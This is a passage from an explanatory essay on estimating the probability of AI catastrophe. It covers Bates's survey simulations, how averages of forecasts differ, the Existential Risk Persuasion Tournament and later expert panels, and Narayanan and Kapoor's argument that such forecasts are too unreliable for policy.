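Alex Bates, a health economist, took a different approach to the same uncertainty in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, another grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI. The fund's central estimate was a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

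Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, using a modified version of Carlsmith's steps. The survey dropped the 2070 deadline and the question of whether AGI would arrive at all, and added a step to exclude cases in which somebody deliberately orders an AGI to do something catastrophic. The average answers gave

0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 0.187

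When asked directly for the overall probability, the same people gave an average of 23.2 percent, fairly close to the result of multiplying their estimates for each step.

Bates then looked at how widely the answers varied. For each of the six questions, a computer picked a respondent at random and took their answer. It multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. About 38 percent of the results fell in the lowest band of risk, and another 13 percent fell between that band and 3 percent. In about 5 percent of the results, the risk was at least 50 percent. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent, and gave 1.6 percent as the best single estimate.

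One low answer can make the product very small, and later answers can't raise it again because none can exceed 100 percent. For example, four answers of 60 percent followed by one of 10 percent give about 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent leaves that unchanged.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. Scott Alexander explained their idea with an example in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see none. The average is misleading here because we want to know the chance that the number is zero. Bates's simulations vary the probability of catastrophe itself, so averaging the results gives the overall probability, which is the figure we want.

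### Which average?

The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50 percent is odds of 1 and 1 percent is odds of 1/99. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product:

√(1 × 1/99) ≈ 0.10, or a probability of about 9 percent

The arithmetic mean of the same two forecasts is 25.5 percent. Bates preferred the geometric mean because an arithmetic mean hardly distinguishes a forecast of 99 percent from one of 99.99 percent, although the second implies a hundred times less chance of being wrong. Defenders of the geometric mean also cite two large tests in which it combined different people's forecasts better than the arithmetic mean did.

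But Bates also described the simulated results as worlds we might be living in, each with its own level of risk. For that purpose the arithmetic mean is correct. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent. The overall probability of catastrophe is

(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0509

Of 1,000 planets in this position, on average 900 would have the low risk, and about one of those would be lost. The other 100 would have the high risk, and about 50 of those would be lost. The total is about 51 planets, or 5.1 percent. The median risk is only 0.1 percent, and the geometric mean of odds corresponds to about 0.2 percent. The risk is probably below 3 percent, even though the overall chance of catastrophe is 5.1 percent.

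Expected value uses the mean, so with eight billion people alive, the expected loss is about 407 million lives. The median would give eight million, because it ignores how bad the worst tenth of the possibilities are. In Bates's simulations, the 5 percent of results with a risk of 50 percent or more contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, so they alone put it above 1.6 percent. The mean of all the simulations was 9.65 percent.

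Uncertainty about independent steps makes the product more spread out without changing its mean. Take two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 20 or 80 percent, so that each averages 50 percent. The four possible products are

| | Second step 20% | Second step 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First step 20% | 4% | 16% |
| First step 80% | 16% | 64% |

Their mean is 25 percent, the same as 50 percent times 50 percent, but their median is 16 percent. With more steps, the median falls further below the mean, which still equals the product of the steps' average probabilities.

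The same is true of the survey. After a reader asked, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the six sets of answers and got 9.74 percent, almost the same as the mean of the 5,000 simulations. The earlier figure of 18.7 percent was higher because it used geometric means of odds, which give extra weight to answers close to 100 percent. The simulations therefore did not show a lower expected risk. Most of the apparent fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent came from applying the geometric mean to the products as well as to the separate steps.

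Mixing up the respondents made a further difference. In an example from another reader, one person gives 10 percent at each of six steps, for a total of one in a million, and another gives 99 percent at each, for a total of 94 percent. If either is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47 percent. But if a computer draws each step's answer from one of them at random, the mean is only 0.545⁶, or 2.6 percent, because most of the draws combine an optimist and a pessimist into a forecaster who doesn't exist. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose from about 9.7 to 17.3 percent. (Some people had skipped questions, so the comparison isn't exact.)

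Bates replied that the essay was about the spread of the results, which no single figure could replace. That part of the argument holds up better, since the geometric mean was still only 2.3 percent when each person's answers were kept together. However, it depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7 percent.

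The spread does matter to anyone who can find out more before acting. Bates compared the problem to buying a house with a 10 percent chance of fire each year, then hearing that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50 percent chance and all the others 1 percent. The buyer should find out who did the wiring, then either replace it or stop worrying. Bates therefore wanted funders to spend more on learning whether the risk from AI is high or low. A good step to study first would be whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts put the chance that containment would fail at 75.9 percent on average, compared with 57.0 percent for the whole group.

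### Changing the numbers and changing the model

Bates described the essay as a study of parameter uncertainty. A search had found eleven models with a probability for each step, but these were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put new numbers into it, so all 5,000 simulations multiplied the same six steps. Changing a model's inputs shows how much the answer depends on them, but not whether the model has the right steps or combines them correctly. Carlsmith's own range of 1 to 40 percent has the same limitation.

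For example, Bates noted that the model assumes only one AGI. If people build twenty and each separately carries a 1.6 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.984²⁰ ≈ 0.28

Twenty AGIs might instead keep each other in check, which would make the total lower than this. A survey about the six original steps could not show which possibility is closer to the truth.

Professional risk modellers have run into the same problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, which dealt mostly with the use of AI in cyberattacks and in attacks with biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The paper found that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding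 it. But modelling these connections takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of parameters, from ten pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten.

Jackson and colleagues compare two recent methods. In 2025 Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed breaking an attack into stages, asking experts for a range of probabilities for each stage, and using simulations to estimate the yearly damage. Early in 2026 Jackson and another group proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that lead to it. In a network, "AI is hard to control" could be a single factor that raises the probability of all six steps, which would fix the correlation error in the earlier example. But the modeller still has to think of that factor, and an ordinary network can't represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

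The workshop reached no agreement on which structure suits which risk. Participants thought that many current models work as lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. They favoured running several models with different structures, as climate scientists do, and treating disagreement between them as information about which assumptions matter. Suppose someone gives Carlsmith's model, with its 5.1 percent, a 90 percent chance of being roughly right, and a model like Soares's, with its 77 percent, the other 10 percent. The combined estimate is

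(0.9 × 0.051) + (0.1 × 0.77) ≈ 0.12

If the risk were zero under the rival model instead, the estimate would fall only to 4.6 percent, the same asymmetry as with the colliders. The weights used in this calculation still need to be justified.

Weather forecasters can set such weights by checking which models predicted yesterday's rain. There is no equivalent record for AI catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the models are meant to help prevent such a record from accumulating. They suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a task. Such a trial can correct one of the probabilities in the chain, but it won't reveal a route to disaster that the modellers left out.

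## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: when events called unlikely happen

Forecasting tournaments allow another partial test. Researchers can ask the same people about human extinction and about events a few years away, then score the nearer forecasts while the distant ones are unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a tournament in 2022. By mid-2025, AI systems had done several things that most participants had thought unlikely.

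### The tournament and its estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people who had made accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments on questions that resolve within about two years. The other 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100.

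*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had explained why an ordinary forecasting tournament suits such questions badly. Ordinary tournaments reward accurate forecasts, but nobody can wait until 2100 for a prize, and it is hard to find earlier events that are good proxies for the distant ones. The organisers therefore also offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

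The institute published the results in 2023, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent.

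Individuals disagreed far more than the medians suggest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. Some superforecasters answered zero, and among the rest the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields, either. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, while only a fifth of the superforecasters did. People willing to spend months arguing about extinction may well take it more seriously than their colleagues, so the 3 percent estimate doesn't represent AI researchers in general.

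### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, despite the bonuses and four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that a result will embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

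The first observation also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks only much more advanced AI will be dangerous should give extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024.

Several participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for comments, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had never changed their mind in a written comment thread and wanted to talk on calls instead. The lack of agreement may therefore partly reflect tiredness and slow replies, and it doesn't show that nobody had a good argument.

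### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed the public and found that the form of a question can greatly change the answers. When researchers asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked for odds of "one in" some number and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison, the median was roughly a million times lower.

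Nobody with a settled opinion would change it by that much, so most of these people were probably taking a cue from the question. Being asked for a percentage suggests an answer between 1 and 99, while a comparison with being struck by lightning suggests a tiny one. The experiment doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

An employee of the institute, commenting on the results, expected the effect to be weaker among experts, who mostly had opinions already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but a reader replied that a weaker effect could still be very large. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' median a thousandfold and the AI experts' ten-thousandfold, the medians would have been 0.00038 and 0.0003 percent, and the disagreement between the two groups would have disappeared. The employee agreed that researchers have hardly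 studied forecasts of very small probabilities, and said that the institute was starting a project on them.

### What had happened by 2025

In September 2025 the institute scored the 38 questions whose answers it knew by then (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). AI had done much better than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

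| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

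AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, in July 2025. The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four questions, but even the experts had given each outcome less than a 50% chance.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did, and the experts were again further off. The experts may have expected faster change in their own fields, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology.

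Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

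The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change does well on such questions until something changes. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a sudden change.

### Bad luck or a bad model?

Unlikely events do sometimes happen to good forecasters. If someone correctly gives a 2.3 percent chance to each of 38 independent events, the chance that at least one of them happens is

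1 − 0.977³⁸ ≈ 0.59

So a critic who searches 38 results for an embarrassing miss will often find one, even when the forecaster has done nothing wrong. But a surprise can also be evidence that the forecaster had the wrong model, and we can use Bayes' rule to weigh that explanation against chance.

Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster was 90 percent sure of a model in which AI progresses slowly, and gave the other 10 percent to a model in which it progresses fast. The slow model gives olympiad gold by 2025 a 1 percent chance, and the fast model gives it 50 percent. The forecaster's overall probability is

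(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.059

When AI wins the gold, each model keeps credit in proportion to how much of this total it contributed:

Slow model: 0.009 ÷ 0.059 ≈ 0.15

Fast model: 0.05 ÷ 0.059 ≈ 0.85

The forecaster was 90 percent sure of slow progress and should now be 85 percent sure of fast progress. If the next question has the same odds under each model, their forecast should rise from about 6 percent to about 43 percent. If AI had failed to win gold, the probability of the fast model would have fallen only from 10 percent to about 5 percent, because failure had an even chance under that model.

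The result depends on how probable the forecaster thought the fast model was beforehand. Someone who gave it one chance in a thousand would still be 95 percent sure of slow progress after the gold medal, and could reasonably attribute the missed forecast to bad luck. A forecaster who had never considered a fast model would have no alternative to shift probability to, and would have to either blame bad luck or start again with new models.

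### Four benchmarks are not four independent tests

The superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI results, which looks much worse than one miss. If the four were independent, we could multiply the group's probabilities:

0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003

This is about one in 32,000. The same calculation gives about one in 500 for the experts, so their model would seem to have been 65 times better.

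But the four results have much the same cause. Developers trained larger and better language models, which tend to improve at mathematics, exams and reading together. A forecaster who misjudged that trend would miss all four results. Multiplying the four probabilities is the same mistake as treating the six steps to catastrophe as independent.

Suppose that each of the four results has a 1 percent chance under the slow model of progress and a 50 percent chance under the fast one. If the results are independent given the pace of progress, all four together raise the probability of the fast model to about 99.9999 percent. If they always occur together, the last three add no evidence to the first, and the probability stays at 85 percent. The real results were somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent. However dependent they were, all four together can't have been more likely than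 the least likely one, so the superforecasters' figures imply at most a 2.3 percent chance of all four.

### More surprises, and some good forecasts

In August and September 2025, just after the olympiad result, the institute surveyed 277 experts for *Wave 2* (2025) of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The experts gave it a 20 percent chance by 2030, as the news site Aigazine reported, and 60 percent by 2040. By August 2026 language models were solving important open problems in mathematics.

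Some forecasters have changed their understanding of AI as well as their numerical forecasts. In 2025 Robert de Neufville thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing new insights at the edge of human knowledge. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this objection no longer holds now that they can solve open problems.

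Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This pattern is more consistent with the fast model than with bad luck.

Some forecasters have predicted AI progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that another group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent.

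### From faster AI to human extinction

Whether faster progress should raise someone's estimate of extinction depends on what they think fast AI would do. Suppose that the forecaster with two models puts the chance of extinction at 0.2 percent if progress is slow and 2 percent if it is fast. In 2022 their overall estimate is

(0.9 × 0.2%) + (0.1 × 2%) = 0.38%

This happens to match the superforecasters' median. After the gold medal it becomes

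(0.15 × 0.2%) + (0.85 × 2%) ≈ 1.7%

The surprise more than quadruples the estimate. But someone who thought extinction had a 0.38 percent chance at either speed should keep that estimate, however surprised they were by the mathematics.

A small survey suggests that many superforecasters are closer to the second position. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and the institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was over 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold, but a wide gap remained even with a tenfold speed-up. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention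 to prevent the worst effects. With only 18 people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about the consequences of fast AI progress.

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions. Where they agreed, the results can't show which side is right about extinction, because an event supports two models equally if both gave it the same probability. The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

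This undercuts a popular argument for the lower figure, that we should trust the superforecasters on extinction because they are better forecasters, since they weren't better than the experts on these questions. It also undercuts the argument that the experts must be right about extinction because they came closer on four AI tests. But the results do give anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress a reason to reconsider. That may include some superforecasters, since the group gave only a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9 percent.

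### The newest estimates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts. The institute compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that superforecasters on the panel have become less sceptical about the pace of AI. Panel members rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047, three years earlier than the median expert.

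The same survey produced another underestimate. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and both groups' medians were about three and a half hours. METR announced a result of three hours and six minutes in May, before the survey closed.

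In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The first and third rows of the table come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the other two from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Who made the estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
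| Median expert, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four leading AI models, with no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

A catastrophe on this scale would leave most people alive, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 3 percent for extinction. The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid. The panel also expects rapid progress to bring large benefits. Forecasts in the next survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, included a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

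The superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction but likely to cause serious harm. Their median forecast was a 70 percent chance that an AI accident or attack would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for the experts.

Each AI figure is the median of four models' answers, which ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent for 2050. The best AI forecasters now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cautions that researchers still don't know how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions. The models were also trained on a great deal of what people have written about AI risk, so their answers are not an independent check on the experts' answers.

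### What did the experts think they were answering?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the "rapid" AI progress scenario as the best description of events. The average answer was 23 percent, which became the paper's best-known figure. The institute at first misreported it as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030, and readers pointed out the mistake.

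Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. They expect 90 percent of the panel to recognise it if it comes, and 20 percent to see it even if it doesn't. Their best guess for the panel's average vote is

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) ≈ 36%

The expert should answer 36 percent, even though they think the chance of rapid progress is only 23 percent. The institute corrected the wording of its report. It defended the question by arguing that it can score a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree whether progress was "really" rapid. This is a fair reason to ask about the vote, but some members probably answered the simpler question instead, and nobody can tell how many. The 23 percent is therefore a poor guide to how much weight the slow and rapid rows of the table deserve.

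The survey's scenarios also drew criticism. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. One critic thought this was so ambitious that sceptics had no sensible option to choose. The institute replied that members only had to pick the closest match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

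## Are AI extinction forecasts too unreliable for policy? Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't use extinction forecasts like these to decide how strictly to regulate AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in principle that a unique event can be given a probability, and say they largely agree with Alexander's defence of the practice. They are happy for researchers to forecast extinction and for companies to use the results. But they argue that nobody has yet given a good enough reason for any particular number, so a government can't use one to justify a costly policy. They think this could change.

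### Three ways to justify a probability

An insurer justifies a probability by pointing to past cases. Its estimate of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20 percent depending on whose records it uses, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to compare with past cases. When people were forecasting a Greek exit from the euro in 2015, no country had ever left. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

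A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is the set of estimates, which several researchers have based on the human brain, of how much computing power AGI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much shakier than those behind the asteroid forecasts, and the estimates don't show whether people could control AGI.

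Forecasters who have neither past cases nor a theory must rely on judgement, and their judgements of AI risk differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a fairly worried AI expert's estimate was at least a hundred times that of a fairly unworried superforecaster. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of 167, so whatever the right figure is, at least one group is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more.

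### Why governments owe an explanation

Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because other people can ignore them, but a government that acts on a forecast imposes the consequences on everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies who would lose by the ban are entitled to a reason, and "forecasters say 10 percent" is not one unless the forecasters can explain the figure.

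Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, similarly distinguish a probability from the confidence it deserves. A jury shouldn't convict someone merely because people like the defendant are usually guilty, however high the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change with further investigation. In an experiment, they varied all three in descriptions of decisions such as a hostage rescue, and each affected how 223 national security professionals judged the decisions.

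Two presidential decisions show why the prospect of new information matters. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they reported low confidence because they couldn't find the rest of the programme. President Bush decided not to bomb the reactor. It was years away from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk. In 2010 President Obama also waited when analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. By the following spring they had run out of ways to learn more, and the people inside might leave. Obama ordered a raid, although the evidence was still circumstantial and his advisers disagreed about it. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 percent, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60 percent.

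Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and reasonably say that AI extinction forecasts have weak evidence and little agreement behind them. They don't discuss the third kind of confidence, which bears on when to act. If further research won't change the estimates, weak evidence alone is not a reason to wait for better evidence.

### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a forecast of extinction, though people often trust other forecasts on that basis. One reason they give is that the usual ways of scoring forecasts hardly penalise people who overestimate rare events.

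The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect log score is zero, and worse scores are more negative.

| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
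|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| One in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

If an event's true probability is one in a million, it almost never happens, and a forecaster who says 1 percent loses only 0.0001 Brier points or 0.01 log points each time it doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1 percent. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take to show this.

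Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. The two policies differ only on the 1 percent of events whose true probability is below ε. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is therefore tiny, about ε²/4 = 0.000025 with the log score and ε³/3 = 0.0000003 with the Brier score. Scores on single questions vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1, because some questions are harder than others and because of luck. The average of *N* scores has a typical error of √(0.1/*N*), which must be smaller than F's advantage before anyone can see it. This requires *N* to be on the order of

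1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the log score

1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect G's overestimates in practice.

The numbers are this large only because F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, difficulty and luck affect both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the noise. Their forecasts are identical on 99 percent of the questions, and the difference on those is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate this case, but the calculation takes only a few lines.

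Let *D* be F's log score minus G's on an event whose true probability *p* is below ε. If the event happens, *D* is ln(*p*/ε), which is negative because F gave it less chance than G did. If it doesn't happen, *D* is very nearly ε − *p*. Weighting each case by its probability and adding up over all values of *p* from 0 to ε gives

mean of *D* ≈ ∫ [*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (ε − *p*)] d*p* = −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4

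variance of *D* ≈ ∫ *p* [ln(*p*/ε)]² d*p* = ε²/4

Both equal 0.000025, so the standard deviation is 0.005. After *N* questions, F's expected lead is 0.000025 × *N*, with a standard deviation of 0.005 × √*N*. F has about a 95 percent chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

√*N* = (1.645 × 0.005) ÷ 0.000025 = 329, so *N* ≈ 108,000

With the Brier score, the mean is ε³/3 and the variance is ε⁴/3, which gives about 81,000 questions. Either way, roughly 100,000 shared questions are enough, instead of a hundred million or a trillion.

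Only about 1,000 of these questions concern events with a probability below 1 percent, and a researcher could leave out the rest because they contribute nothing. Simple arithmetic shows why 1,000 is about right. G gives each of those events a 1 percent chance, so G's forecasts imply that ten will happen, but on average only five will.

A larger overestimate is easier to catch. Suppose someone assigns a 1 percent probability to events whose real probability is one in a million. If the 1 percent were right, the chance that 300 independent events would all fail to happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so 300 questions would usually expose the mistake. Confirming a very low forecast is much harder. Showing that the probability is one in a million rather than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 questions on which the event didn't happen.

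So G's overestimates are detectable in principle, although 1,000 rare events is a lot for any tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reason to distrust track records. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record wouldn't make us believe it. Similarly, someone might correctly forecast 1,000 rare floods, plane crashes and bankruptcies by using good base rates, but that skill wouldn't carry over to extinction, which has no base rate.

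They also point out that underestimating a rare event can be very costly. Under the log score, one event that happens after a forecast of zero ruins a record forever. They infer that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end. But the log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the risk is 0.01 percent and gives a 10 percent chance to its being 5 percent. The forecast that does best is the mean:

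(0.9 × 0.01%) + (0.1 × 5%) ≈ 0.5%

This mean is 50 times the median, which Narayanan and Kapoor suggest may be closer to what we call a person's true belief. But the mean is the overall probability of the event, as in Bates's simulations, so reporting it does not inflate the risk.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The 2022 tournament paid bonuses for predicting other participants' answers, following an idea from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). In that method, organisers split forecasters with good records into two separate teams and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If the other team is skilled and working hard, the best way to predict its median should be to look for the true answer.

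In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Any of these answers is stable once all three have chosen it, because anyone who switches loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and that such work leads everyone to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

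In a randomised test on questions with known answers, forecasters scored with this method were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group that had no incentive to be accurate. Karger and his co-authors then used the method to rank 13 American policies by how much they would reduce deaths from COVID-19.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept these results but doubt that they apply to AI extinction, where serious work may not bring people closer to the truth. The first tournament's published medians also give future participants an obvious number to copy. Charlie could enter 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' median, and expect a good score without doing any research. Closer agreement among the next tournament's forecasts may therefore be little evidence that they are more accurate. Copying could keep the estimates too low just as easily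 as too high.

### Too high or too low?

Unreliable estimates can be too high or too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the reasons why AI extinction forecasts might be too high. They argue that people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that giving a high probability of doom can show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community. They add that many forecasters belong to the effective altruism movement or were already worried about existential risk.

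These biases are plausible, and some of the worried researchers acknowledge them. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They leave those reasons out, partly because they find them less persuasive but mainly because people use high estimates to justify restricting freedom, so anyone who wants restrictions must defend their estimate against the charge that it is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor would examine the opposite biases if someone proposed restrictions because of a low estimate.

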